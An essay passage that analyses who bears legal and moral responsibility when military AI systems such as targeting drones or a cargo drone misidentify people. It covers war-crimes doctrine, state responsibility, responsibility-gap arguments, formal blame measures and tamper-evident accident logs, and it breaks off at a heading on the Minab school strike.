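It is hard to find anyone to prosecute for the driver's death. The drone cannot commit a crime. The operator launched it at what everyone believed were tanks, and the developer had never seen it confuse a harvester with a tank. Kgomosotho explains that an honest mistake can excuse a commander if a sensible officer who had taken every feasible precaution might also have made it. Kgomosotho adds that a machine's error is not a mistake in this legal sense, because a machine has no judgement that could be reasonable or unreasonable. A court would therefore have to decide whether it was reasonable for the commander to rely on the drone, which it probably was after 400 error-free trials in the same conditions.

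Command responsibility does not help the prosecutor either. This doctrine makes commanders criminally liable for crimes by subordinates under their effective control if the commanders had enough warning of the crimes and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Courts differ on how much warning is enough, and Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) compare two tests in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*. Article 28 of the Rome Statute covers a military commander who knew of the crimes or, "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known". The appeals judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal required more in the case of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat commander. They rejected negligence as a basis for liability and required that information giving notice of the crimes was actually available to the commander.

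Under the Yugoslavia tribunal's test, a commander's knowledge that a drone could hit the wrong vehicle would not be enough. The Rome Statute's test is easier to meet, but a system that acts in seconds may give no warning before the harm. Both tests also require a subordinate to have committed a crime. The operator committed none, and the drone is not a subordinate. A prosecutor would have to charge the commander for ordering the attack.

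Chris Jenks, a law professor writing in the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*, considers a case in which a piloted aircraft and an AI-enabled one each mistake a school for a command post, and their shared commander sends both out again. In his view, the commander becomes criminally liable once further unlawful strikes are foreseeable and preventable. He also discusses the lawyer Geoff Corn's idea that people who test or buy a weapon could be liable if they should have foreseen such an error and did nothing to limit the risk. Jenks concludes that nobody is criminally liable for the first accident if nobody could reasonably have foreseen it.

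### Knowingly leaving the tested conditions

A week later, the developer warns the brigade that in poor light the drone mistakes about one harvester in ten for a tank. The approved use still covers only daylight. At dusk, scouts report tanks beside a village where farmers are bringing in the crop. The commander has read the warning and could wait until morning at little cost, but sends five drones. If each comes across one harvester and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one drone strikes a farmer is

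$$1-0.9^5\approx 0.41$$

This order looks reckless, since the commander knew of the risk and could have waited. A written intended use makes recklessness easier to prove, because it shows the commander knew the limit. But crossing the limit isn't always reckless. If the tanks were about to overrun a field hospital, the same 41% might be a risk worth taking.

A case is harder to judge when the commander doesn't know the size of the risk. If the manual's only warning is that nobody has tested the drone at dusk, the commander knows there is some danger but not whether the error rate is 1% or 50%. Wood and Rebera argue that using an opaque system may be negligent when users can foresee that its unpredictability will be dangerous. But negligence is a lower standard than recklessness. A commander who never opened the manual may be negligent without being reckless, which is a good reason to make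 commanders acknowledge the limits in writing before they receive the drones.

Whether recklessness is enough for a war crime depends on the court. The Yugoslavia tribunal convicted General Stanislav Galić over the siege of Sarajevo and held that "wilfully" attacking civilians includes doing so recklessly. Judges at the International Criminal Court disagreed at first. In 2007 a pre-trial chamber in Thomas Lubanga's case said that accepting a known risk could be enough, but in 2009 another chamber, in Jean-Pierre Bemba's case, said it could not. Later judgments have required near-certainty, and a 41% risk is well below that.

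Scholars also disagree, largely about how to read the Rome Statute's requirement of intent and knowledge "unless otherwise provided". Some think this exception allows the older customary standard, which includes recklessness. Others point out that the drafters considered a clause on recklessness and left it out. The text supports the second view, at least for attacks on civilians, because the Statute defines that crime as "intentionally directing" an attack at them.

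Oddly, under the Rome Statute a commander can be guilty of a subordinate's war crime for failing to notice what a careful officer would have noticed, yet a commander who knowingly sends an unreliable weapon towards a village may be innocent. States can still charge the second commander under national law or military discipline, for example with neglecting a duty or causing death by recklessness.

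### Why states can be responsible without a culprit

The harvester driver's government could instead make a claim against the attacking state. Conduct by a state's armed forces counts as the state's own, so the government would mainly have to show that the conduct breached an international obligation. Boutin explains in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* that a claimant generally need not prove fault or intent, though a few rules, such as the ban on genocide, do require proof of intent.

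Boutin thinks AI raises one difficulty. The law of state responsibility assumes human conduct, so a harm that did not originate in any person's act or omission could not make a state responsible. She therefore looks for the human decision that did most to cause the harm:

- If the operator can see the target directly and uses AI only as an aid, the operator's conduct is enough.
- If an air-defence system fires automatically, the relevant conduct is usually that of the people who decided to activate it and set its limits.
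- If software recommends targets faster than anyone can assess them, the operator's approval may count for little, and the decision to adopt and deploy the system matters more.

Other lawyers consider this unnecessary, since whatever a state's armed forces do is attributable to the state whether or not they use AI. Malik and colleagues reason similarly about military cyber systems. For an ordinary attack, the two views lead to the same result, because someone always bought the weapon and someone deployed it. Boutin's approach is more useful for finding evidence. In the case of the fast recommendations, an investigator following it would look beyond the operator's click to the meeting where officials approved the software.

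Boutin also considers future systems so independent that no human decision clearly causes what they do. A state could be responsible for these systems as it is for an agent acting on its instructions, but she dislikes this solution because it treats software as an agent in its own right. She would rather keep people in control.

Boutin concludes that there is no responsibility gap for states. That is right about attributing the conduct to a state, but a claimant must also prove a breach. If the commander at noon took every feasible precaution and did not expect excessive harm, the attack may have been lawful, and the state would then owe nothing for the driver's death under these rules. In the attack at dusk, the state may have failed to take feasible precautions, and the driver's government could argue this without proving what the commander intended. To cover the noon attack as well, states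 would have to agree on strict liability, which requires payment even when nobody broke a rule. Boutin thinks they should discuss it.

A state responsible for unlawful conduct must stop it, make reparation and, where appropriate, give assurances that it won't happen again. With software, stopping could mean withdrawing a version from every unit that has it. The driver's family usually cannot enforce these duties themselves, so they need a government to take up the claim. An international court can hear that claim only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction.

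### Duties when a state builds or buys a system

A state can break its obligations before anyone uses a military AI system, since international responsibility doesn't require damage. The Geneva Conventions oblige states to respect humanitarian law and ensure respect for it. Boutin argues that this duty covers how a state designs, trains and tests military AI, in addition to the separate duty to review new weapons. If engineers find that a system cannot comply with a rule, the state must stop the project or change it so that people do what the system cannot.

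The same applies when a state buys a system. It has to ask the supplier how the system was built and then run its own tests, and neither secrecy nor technical complexity excuses a failure to do so. Boutin calls such a failure "wilful blindness". A contract that makes the supplier list a model's known weaknesses therefore helps the buyer meet a legal duty. A ministry that accepted a model for "any lawful use" and never asked where it fails would be in a weak legal position after an accident.

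States also have duties regarding what others do with their systems. If one member of a coalition supplies AI-generated target lists and another strikes those targets without proper checks, Boutin thinks the supplier can become responsible once it knows about this, for instance because the same mistakes keep happening. A government that exports targeting software knowing that the buyer will use it for unlawful attacks is in a similar position. Governments must also take reasonable steps to regulate companies within their jurisdiction, so developers' duties are partly the state's concern.

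### The comparison with wars without AI

Jenks argues that the law has never guaranteed a culprit for every death, though someone who expects one will see the noon attack as a failure of the law. The law allows some accidental harm to civilians and gives victims no remedy if the attack was lawful. Even in ordinary combat, investigators often cannot establish who was responsible. Jenks imagines a crewed and an uncrewed weapon that carry out identical missions for the same commander and cause the same lawful harm to civilians. He asks why anyone should judge the two attacks differently.

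This is a fair challenge to principles like Singapore's, which make people responsible for outcomes whenever AI is involved. If a pilot had mistaken the harvester for a tank, few people would insist that someone must be guilty. If a drone makes that mistake half as often as pilots do, refusing to use it because no one can be punished for the remaining errors would lead to more deaths. Armies should compare AI with real pilots and intelligence officers, who get tired and frightened and misread pictures.

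But Jenks compares single attacks, and AI also changes the number of attacks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that a US Army corps using the Maven Smart System needed 20 people for targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. Shereshevsky contrasts human analysts who find 100 lawful targets a year with software that proposes 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If an army attacked every target and 5% of the attacks hit civilians through honest mistakes, such mistakes would rise from 5 a year to more than 900. To keep them at 5, the error rate would have to fall to about one in 3,650. Even if the army attacked only a tenth of the software's targets, there would be about 90 mistakes a year, and possibly nobody would be guilty for any of them.

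Shereshevsky himself is concerned about attacks that involve no mistake. The law permits armed forces to attack military targets but doesn't require them to attack every one, and in past wars they showed restraint partly because they had too few analysts. Software removes that shortage. He and the lawyer Yuval Shany discuss stricter rules for strikes that rely on such software, such as presuming a strike unlawful if expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed number, or allowing these strikes only against especially valuable targets. Shereshevsky admits it would be hard to define a valuable target, and that a fixed number could encourage defenders to hide among civilians. He also notes that nobody yet knows whether armies in a bitter urban war would destroy much less without the software.

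Drones with the same software also make the same mistakes, whereas one pilot's confusion about a harvester does not spread to other pilots. The first death may have been unforeseeable, but by the tenth, someone should have read the reports and grounded the drones. Jenks's tolerance for accidents therefore applies much better to the first accident than to later ones, and only if the armed force records its mistakes and reports them to every unit using the same version of the software.

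## Ways to divide responsibility for an outcome

By the tenth harvester, several people may be at fault, such as an officer who ignored the accident reports and an engineer who had a fix ready but never sent it out. But some philosophers have argued that when a machine has learned its own behaviour, there may be no responsibility to divide between them.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), he argued that manufacturers answer for errors and defects in ordinary products, but lack the control that would justify blame when a learning machine acts in ways they cannot foresee. In an example from The Forge, an Australian defence publication, a battlefield system might learn to treat certain movements or communications as signs of enemy activity, although no engineer wrote such a rule. Matthias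 thought society had to choose between banning such machines and accepting harms for which nobody is responsible.

Three years later, Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons and argued by elimination. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) restates his argument that if an autonomous weapon kills the wrong person, responsibility must lie with its developers, its user or the weapon itself. The developers cannot control what the weapon does, and they may have warned the buyer that it could make mistakes. The commander who launched it did not pick the target. Nobody can meaningfully punish the weapon. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

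Sparrow's claim about the commander is the weakest step in his argument. We blame a person who lets an untrained dog into a playground when it bites a child, even though that person did not choose which child it would bite. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) makes a similar point about Sparrow's case. The commander chose to activate the weapon, and anyone who knows that it will act on its own can foresee that it may make errors. The commander is therefore responsible for taking that risk, though it may have been a reasonable one. The commander whose drone had passed 400 trials without an error knew only that a mistake was possible, as every driver knows that a crash is possible.

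Zena Assaad, an engineer at the Australian National University, doubts that there is a responsibility gap. She writes in Asia Times that people make decisions at every stage of a system's life, from planning and design to maintenance, so its faults result from many human choices. She points out that nobody asks whether a landmine was at fault. But a landmine does the same thing whenever someone steps on it, whereas Matthias was writing about machines whose makers cannot predict what they will do. A long chain of human decisions also shows only that people contributed to the harm, and each of them may have acted reasonably.

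Simpson accepts the possibility of a "blameworthiness gap", although he thinks that some person or institution is always responsible for what a weapon does. He accepts it only if the weapon puts civilians at less risk than an army without it would, and at the lowest risk that is technologically feasible. The army also may not protect its own soldiers by shifting danger onto civilians.

Besides failing to identify a culprit, an army can also fail to explain a harm or to prevent it. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which is about people who work with drone swarms in emergencies, describes a gap in public accountability, when citizens get no explanation from the institutions involved, and a gap in active responsibility, when nobody is aware, capable or motivated enough to prevent the harm. Even if nobody deserves blame, an army can address the first gap by publishing an explanation,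 and the second by giving a particular officer the job of reading accident reports and the power to ground the drones.

In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2026), Elke Schwarz argues that the responsibility gap remains unresolved because the debate has drifted from moral questions to legal compliance and building "responsible" technology. She wants people to treat responsibility as something they owe to those affected by the use of force. A formula for dividing blame cannot meet that demand, though it can stop an institution from shifting blame to a machine.

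### Accepting responsibility in advance

People could accept responsibility beforehand for what a system does, even if nobody can foresee it. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed this in 2022 and called it a "moral gambit". People who design, develop or deploy an autonomous weapon do so knowing that they cannot predict all its effects, hoping that nothing terrible happens, and accepting responsibility if it does. Taddeo and Blanchard think this is permissible only for non-lethal systems, because being willing to take the blame does not justify risking lives.

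Devitt's advance control directive, which a commander writes after training with the system, could put such an acceptance into practice. Preparation, such as a week of trials, matters more than the signature because it gives the commander some basis for accepting the risk. A commander who signs because a superior has ordered it within hours has taken on a duty without the means to fulfil it.

Acceptance also works better for some kinds of responsibility than for others. A ministry can promise to compensate the victims of any accident, and a commander can promise to explain what happened. But people cannot make themselves guilty by volunteering, so a commander who took every reasonable care is not guilty of wrongdoing if an accident happens, even after signing a form to accept responsibility.

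### Operators who absorb the blame

The opposite danger is that an institution finds someone to blame too easily. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a moral crumple zone. Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the driver, an operator can absorb the blame for a failure and protect the organisation that built or bought the system. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) interprets her warning as one against blaming the visible operator when effective control lies elsewhere.

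Simpson imagines an extreme case, a ship's defence system that must hit 1,000 incoming drones in five seconds. The operator has to hold down a button for it to keep firing, so in a formal sense she approves every shot, one every five milliseconds. If the system hits the wrong thing, the navy can blame her because she was holding down the button. Simpson calls this exploitative, because the operator had neither the time nor the information to decide anything.

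A commander with more time can be in a similar position. An article in The Cove, an Australian Army publication, describes commanders who must answer for AI target recommendations that they neither built nor reviewed and cannot fully audit within ninety seconds. The article notes that Australia's defence AI policy of March 2026 sets out principles but no operational standard for how much checking is enough.

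Armies often explain civilian deaths by pointing to bad apples, who meant to kill, or mad apples, who had lost the ability to judge. Devitt (2022) describes a third kind, the "cooked apple", a good soldier whom the institution has put in an impossible position. Devitt expects society to punish operators after an incident, while the people who create, deploy and maintain the decision system face little accountability. The operators may also suffer lasting psychological harm from taking part in something they could not control.

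Devitt argues that a person can deserve blame only if they had knowledge and a free choice, and were also able to intervene. To check these conditions, she proposes adding questions about responsibility to an established method of interviewing people about difficult decisions. An armed force could ask these questions during exercises, to find problems before anyone dies. If operators say they never felt able to reject a recommendation, the force can no longer plausibly treat their approval as a safeguard.

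These conditions protect operators from unfair blame. But an operator who had the time, information and authority to stop something, and didn't bother to look, is not a moral crumple zone and can fairly be blamed.

### A crate dropped in fog

Suppose an army uses a cargo drone to drop crates of water and ammunition to troops in the hills. Before each drop, the drone's software scans the ground for people and recommends "drop" or "hold". The operator must then look at a thermal image, which shows body heat, and decide whether to drop. The drone is approved for use only when visibility is at least one kilometre.

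One morning, fog cuts visibility to 400 metres, and the software fails to detect a shepherd crossing the drop zone. It advises "drop". The operator is running late and releases the crate without opening the thermal image, which would have shown the shepherd. The crate kills him. A company built the software, and a commander had authorised the flight despite the weather.

The death was foreseeable, so there is no responsibility gap of the kind Matthias described. The company and the army disagree only about how much responsibility each should bear, which depends heavily on the rule an inquiry applies.

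### Inside or outside the intended use

The simplest rule holds the developer responsible for harm within the intended use and the user responsible for harm outside it. The drop at 400 metres was outside the intended use, so the army is responsible for all of the harm. This rule is easy to apply, and it gives the developer a reason to test right up to the stated limits and the user a reason to observe them.

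The problem arises at the boundary. If visibility had been 1,010 metres instead of 990, with the same missed shepherd and the same unopened image, all responsibility would have moved from the army to the company, despite the operator's carelessness.

The army might avoid that result by counting the thermal check as part of the intended use, since the statement can list required human decisions as well as weather. But then any drop made without the check would fall outside the intended use. Even if the software missed half the people on a clear day, the company could still say that the operator should have looked. It would also have reason to add duties to the manual until almost every accident involved a breach of one.

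A departure from the intended use may also have nothing to do with the harm. Suppose a bug made the software ignore the camera for ten seconds every hour, whatever the weather, and the shepherd crossed during those ten seconds. The fog would still put the drop outside the approved use, although it did not contribute to the software's mistake. The rule could be changed to shift responsibility only when the departure contributed to the harm, but an inquiry would then have to investigate causes, which the simple rule was meant to avoid.

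The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for civilian AI. The Act places most duties for high-risk AI systems on the provider, roughly the developer. Anyone who changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk becomes its provider and takes on those duties, which include managing risks and keeping technical documentation. The original provider generally has to supply the information the new one needs, unless it clearly ruled out such a change.

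The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not apply to the army's cargo drone. It might apply if a civilian agency used the same type of drone to deliver medicine after a flood. Its rule also transfers duties rather than blame for a particular accident, so it is a better model for handling gradual changes of purpose than a single incident in fog. Under such a rule, a navy that started using its harbour drone to choose boats for customs searches would have to test how well the drone tells one boat from another.

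*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) proposes almost the reverse for cyber weapons. Its draft treaty text makes a state responsible for harm that a system causes "within the parameters of its deployment authorisation", even if no person approved the particular attack. To avoid responsibility, the state must prove both that people had enough control when it deployed the system and that the system acted outside its programmed limits.

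The two approaches can work together, because they settle different disputes. A foreign victim needs someone to claim from, and the state that authorised the system is easy to identify. The state can pay and then try to recover the money from the developer if the system failed within its tested limits. A contract could give the state this right even where the law gives military contractors some immunity from victims' claims.

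### How close each failure came to deciding the outcome

The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from causes and ignore boundaries. They give each cause a score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{degree of responsibility}=\frac{1}{k+1}$$

Here *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this cause alone. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each winning vote is decisive, so *k* is 0 and each winning voter scores 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch before one vote could be decisive, so *k* is 5 and each voter scores 1/6.

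In the hills, correcting either of the two safeguard failures alone would have saved the shepherd. If the software had advised "hold", the operator would have held the crate, and if the operator had opened the image, the software's mistake would not have mattered. So *k* is 0 for both failures, and each scores 1.

Now suppose the army had set up the drone differently. Too many false alarms were leaving troops without water, so the drone now drops its crate on schedule unless the software detects a person and the operator confirms it on the thermal image. With the same two failures, correcting only one would not have stopped the drop. The software's failure would be decisive only if the operator had looked, and vice versa. That is one change, so *k* is 1, and each failure scores 1/2.

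The second arrangement is much more dangerous. If the software misses a person 2% of the time and the operator skips the check 2% of the time, independently, the chances that a person in the drop zone gets hit are

$$0.02\times0.02=0.04\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-0.98^2\approx4\%$$

The risk is about a hundred times higher, yet each party's score has halved. The officer who chose the second arrangement would also score 1/2, but only if the investigator thought to include that choice.

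The method also produces too many causes. In the original arrangement, the commander who authorised the flight scores 1, because without the flight there would have been no drop. The shepherd, who could have taken another path, also scores 1. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014), a later review, takes normality into account, since people are less inclined to call something a cause if it is typical. It is normal for a shepherd to cross a pasture, but abnormal for an operator to skip a required check unless every operator does it. An inquiry therefore has to decide whether "normal" means what the unit usually does or what its rules require.

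Chockler and Halpern distinguish blame from responsibility. A person's degree of blame is the degree of responsibility they should have expected to have, given what they knew before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

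The same method works for the operator. Suppose people are in the drop zone on 5% of occasions and the software never raises a false alarm. In clear weather it misses 2% of people, but in fog it misses 60%. The chance that someone is below when the software advises "drop" is

$$\frac{0.05\times0.02}{0.05\times0.02+0.95}\approx0.1\%\qquad\text{or, in fog,}\qquad\frac{0.05\times0.6}{0.05\times0.6+0.95}\approx3\%$$

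An operator who had seen only the clear-weather figure would have a degree of blame of about 0.001, while one who knew the figure for fog would have about 0.03. If the figure for fog was in a manual that the operator should have read, an inquiry can reasonably use it even if the operator didn't know it. If the company knew the figure and left it out of the manual, the operator's ignorance counts against the company.

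The company can consider many more drops than any one operator can. Suppose operators skip the check one time in ten. On each foggy drop, the chance that somebody is below, the software misses them and nobody looks is 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.3%. Over 500 such drops, the chance of at least one accident is about 78%. An accident that seems unlikely to each operator may therefore seem likely to the company, if it knows how customers use the drone.

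The scores leave out a person's intentions and the alternatives they had, as Chockler and Halpern say. In the fog example, an operator who was late because troops had run out of water would get the same score as one who was late because of lunch.

### How much the operator adds to the machine's advice

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, object that a measure like 1/(*k* + 1) applies only to one known event. System designers want to know how much the operator will contribute on average across all the situations that may arise. Douer and Meyer therefore measure how much of the final decision cannot be predicted from the machine's output.

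They use entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain event has none. If *Y* is the machine's advice and *Z* is the action that follows, the human share is

$$\text{Resp}(Z)=\frac{H(Z\mid Y)}{H(Z)}$$

The numerator is the uncertainty about the action that remains once we know the advice. The human share is 0 if the operator always follows the advice, because no uncertainty remains, and 1 if the action is unrelated to the advice, because all of it remains.

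Suppose the cargo drone advises "drop" half the time and "hold" half the time, and the operator overrides 5% of each. Drops and holds are then equally common, so *H*(*Z*) is one bit. The uncertainty left after the advice is

$$-(0.05\log_2 0.05+0.95\log_2 0.95)\approx0.29\text{ bits}$$

so the human share is about 29%. It is well above 5% because rare overrides are hard to predict, and each one therefore carries a lot of information.

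Even a diligent operator can have a low share of responsibility. Douer and Meyer model a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, with an operator who has some independent information and makes the final decision. The better the machine, the more a rational operator should rely on its advice, and the smaller the human share becomes. They conclude that human responsibility is often low even when the human has major functions, and that policies of keeping "humans in the loop" are therefore misleading. A buyer could use the measure to check whether a required human approval affects the outcome.

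The human share is a poor guide to who was at fault for what happened to the shepherd. An operator who ignored the software and tossed a coin would have a share of 100%, while one who studied every thermal image and found that the software was right every time would have a share of zero. The share also depends on how often each kind of advice comes up, even if the operator's behaviour doesn't change. If 90% of the advice is "drop" and the operator still overrides 5% of each kind, the human share rises from 29% to 49%.

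The remaining 71% in the first calculation is the part of the action that the machine's output predicts. That output depends on the company's training pictures, the army's settings and the weather, so the 71% isn't the developer's share either. *Z* also covers only the choice between dropping and holding the crate, not what the crate hits, so it is of little use for assessing outcomes in Singapore's sense.

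Real operators may not behave as the formula assumes. In a second paper, *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) call the model normative, meaning that it describes an ideal operator, and treat whether it predicts people's actual behaviour as a separate question. The model also assumes that the operator knows how good the machine is and that its performance does not change. Fog can violate both assumptions if it degrades the machine's performance and the operator does not know by how much.

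### Naming people in advance

An institution can also decide in advance who will answer for what. *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024), the UK Ministry of Defence's main policy on dependable AI, tells defence organisations to assign roles and responsibilities and to identify the AI applications they use, develop or plan. The ministry says each of its organisations has since nominated a Responsible AI Senior Officer.

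*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes Australia's rules, which require every function that uses AI to have an identifiable Accountable Officer for its actions, outcomes and decisions. Nobody may transfer that accountability to a technology. Officers can delegate authority down the chain of command, but they must document each delegation and each transfer of accountability to another officer.

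Handover records matter because soldiers change posts. Suppose one officer approved the cargo drone in March and moved to another base in July, and the shepherd died in October. If the handover wasn't recorded, the new officer can say that someone else approved the drone, and the first officer can say that it was no longer theirs. A record lets an inquiry ask the new officer what they checked when they took over.

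Named roles help most before an accident, because somebody knows that it is their job to read the fog warning. They are less useful for dividing blame afterwards, because a named officer may be blamed despite having had no budget for trials and no power to ground the drone. Naming one officer can also lead everybody else to think that the problem is not theirs. A ministry can appoint its own staff but not the company's engineers, so a contract would have to name someone at the company with the power to delay a release.

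For the cargo drone, the company might name the engineer who certifies the visibility limit. The army might name the officer who approves the drone's use, the commander who authorises each flight and the operator who makes each drop. Each would have a written duty and the power to refuse. After the accident, investigators could compare these duties with the drone's logs. They would learn that the commander and the operator both failed, but not which failure was worse.

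### Why shares need not add up to one

In the original arrangement, the company's software and the operator both scored 1 for the same death. Both scores can be right, because one party's greater responsibility for its conduct doesn't reduce the other's. The operator's failure to look was just as careless whether the software was good or bad, and the company's failure to disclose a weakness in fog would be just as serious if the operator had been careful.

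*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) reaches a similar view by setting out what each role requires. The provider must supply a system that people can oversee, the deployer must assign a competent overseer, and the overseer must guard against harm the system could do to others. One party's duty does not cancel another's, so the result is "an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap". This approach helps when several people did something wrong. If they all met their duties, many people must explain their actions, but none of them is to blame.

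Shares of compensation do have to add up to the whole, because the shepherd's family should be compensated for its loss once. But if each share were a score divided by the total, the company's share would depend on how many army decisions counted. With the company and the operator at 1 each, the company would pay half, and the army would pay the other half on the operator's behalf. If the commander's decision to fly also counted, the company's share would fall to a third. If the army had also required a second officer to approve the flight, the company would pay only a quarter, although its software was no better.

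A fairer approach would let the family claim the full amount from either party, and the company and the army would agree on their shares in advance by contract, as insurers do. The contract could give more weight to failures that were easy to prevent. For example, opening a thermal image or adding a sentence about fog to a manual takes a few seconds.

### Whom people blame

Public reactions influence whom governments investigate, and members of the public do not apply any of these formulas. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments in which people judged stories where a human used an AI system and harm followed. When the story also included a developer, participants rated the user as less responsible, especially if the AI had moderate agency, but their ratings of the AI hardly changed. They also judged a developer who had ignored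 safety evaluations for profit about as harshly as one who had never carried them out.

People treat responsibility to some extent as a fixed amount, so that giving more to one party leaves less for the others, but they do this mainly when dividing it among humans. An inquiry that mentions only the operator will probably make the operator look more blameworthy than one that also describes the company's tests. This is one way an operator can become a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, even if nobody sets out to find a scapegoat.

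*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes an earlier survey in which respondents held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, but expected developers to pay more. In another survey, based on publicised AI failures, people who read that an AI had committed a moral violation thought the AI had acted more wrongly, but did not think worse of the programmers, users or organisation behind it.

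Blaming a machine creates a practical problem because a machine cannot pay or apologise. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* has mock jurors divide fault in civil cases, first with the AI as an option and then without it, to find out who receives the machine's share. The paper's term for this shift in blame is "blame leakage". Suppose jurors in the fog case gave 40% to the drone, 35% to the company and 25% to the operator. If they then removed the drone and kept the ratio between the other two shares, the company would have 58% and the operator 42%. If the drone's 40% all went to the operator, as the nearest human, the operator would have 65%.

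These studies cover civilian cases, and people may react differently in a war, when the operator is one of their own soldiers and the victim is a foreigner. The studies also measure people's opinions, which may not be fair. But a government that wants the public to accept an inquiry's findings should explain from the start what the developer, the commander and the operator each did.

### The records that every rule needs

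None of the rules works without evidence, and each needs different evidence about the shepherd's death:

| Rule | What an investigator has to establish |
|---|---|
| Inside or outside the intended use | The visibility at the time of the drop, and the limits then in force |
| Degree of responsibility | How the drone combined the software's advice with the operator's decision, and what it would have done if either had been different |
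| Information measure | The software's advice and the operator's decision on hundreds of earlier drops |
| Named roles | Who held each post that morning, and what they knew and could refuse |

An ordinary log may not be enough to settle these points, because the people who keep it may also be under suspicion. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) proposes a log that nobody can change unnoticed. Every person or machine signs each message it sends, lists the earlier messages it acted on and states what effect the message should have. Software groups the messages into batches and computes a mathematical fingerprint for each batch. Each fingerprint also covers the previous batch, so a later change to any message would show. Every party keeps a copy of the fingerprints.

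After an accident, Audita first discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome. It scores the rest with a version of Chockler and Halpern's measure, then reruns the events without each supposed cause to check that the harm becomes less likely. Its report separates four questions from the law of negligence: what duty each party had, whether they breached it, whether the breach made a difference and how much harm followed. A company that failed to update its manual would still be in breach if the operator had never opened it, but the report would record that the breach did not cause the harm.

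Most logs would have no entry for the skipped thermal check, because they record only what happened. Audita lists required actions beforehand, so that a missing one can count as a cause. Du and Chen tested it on 74 simulated accidents in which a machine struck a maintenance worker because nobody had ordered it to stop. Audita attributed every accident to the missing order, whereas a method that considered only recorded actions always attributed it to the innocent party that had acted.

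The researchers also compared Audita with language models that read the logs and named a culprit. On 300 simulated accidents that were nobody's fault, Audita blamed nobody, while the language models named someone in every run, although the prompt allowed them to answer "none". Armed forces that use a language model to speed up accident inquiries could therefore end up blaming people who were not at fault. In a separate test on teams of language models solving school mathematics problems, Audita's error in assigning responsibility was 0.16, compared with 0.59 for a language-model judge.

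Most of these scores measure how well a method recovers responsibility as the researchers define it, using Chockler and Halpern's measure together with a list of duties. Audita uses the same definition, which gives it an advantage over methods that do not. Showing that software can apply the definition accurately does not answer the objection that the commander and the shepherd both scored 1. Audita also depends on assumptions that are hard to meet in a war. It cannot account for influence outside the recorded messages, such as a commander shouting across the room that the drop is late.

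Du and Chen's most useful finding for Singapore's principle may be that the standard of duty often determines who is culpable. When they kept the facts the same and changed only that standard, the verdict on who was culpable flipped in about 70% of cases. Even with a perfect log, the company and the army would still argue over whether the operator had to open the thermal image on every drop or only when in doubt. The statement of intended use has to specify which before the flight.

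### Secrecy and trade secrets

Even a complete record helps only if someone who can demand an answer can read it. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) warns that "Traceability is not Accountability". The army might be able to trace everything that happened on the morning the shepherd died and never explain it to anyone. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* notes that accountability also requires a forum to which people owe their explanation.

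Military secrecy can remove the forum where a state would answer for an outcome. Malik and colleagues point out that a state can satisfy every evidentiary requirement of international law internally and disclose none of the evidence at home. Secrecy is often justified, since an enemy could use a log of how poorly a drone sees in fog to decide when to move. Democracies already have committees and inspectors who read classified intelligence files. Similar bodies could read accident logs and publish their conclusions without the technical details.

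Sealed logs could help such a body check, after an accident, that nobody had altered the messages. The army would give it a fingerprint of each day's log, which would reveal nothing about operations. The body would still need legal power to make the army hand over the messages themselves.

Trade secrets can also prevent the army itself from finding out what happened. To show that another version of the software would have detected the shepherd, an investigator has to run both versions on the same images. Audita can repeat events exactly only if the investigator has the original model and fixed settings. If the model runs on the company's servers, repeated runs give only a statistical answer, and if the company has replaced the model since October, the investigator may not be able to run the original.

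An investigator could find out whether the software failed without the company revealing its training methods. The contract could require the company to deposit a sealed copy of every version the army uses with a third party. After an accident, the third party would run the relevant version on the images from the accident and report the results. To learn why the software failed, the investigator would also need the company's records of its training data and tests, which might show, for example, that the training pictures contained no fog. A company that refuses to show those records to anyone, even under a duty of confidentiality, should not be able to use their absence to shift the blame to the operator.

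## Responsibility for the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The school stood next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) and had once been part of it, and an American target database still listed the building as military. The US was planning its attacks with Palantir's Maven Smart System, so many people suspected that AI had picked the school. As of late September, the Pentagon had not published its investigation, and almost all public information about the cause came from anonymous officials.

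### The strike and the death toll

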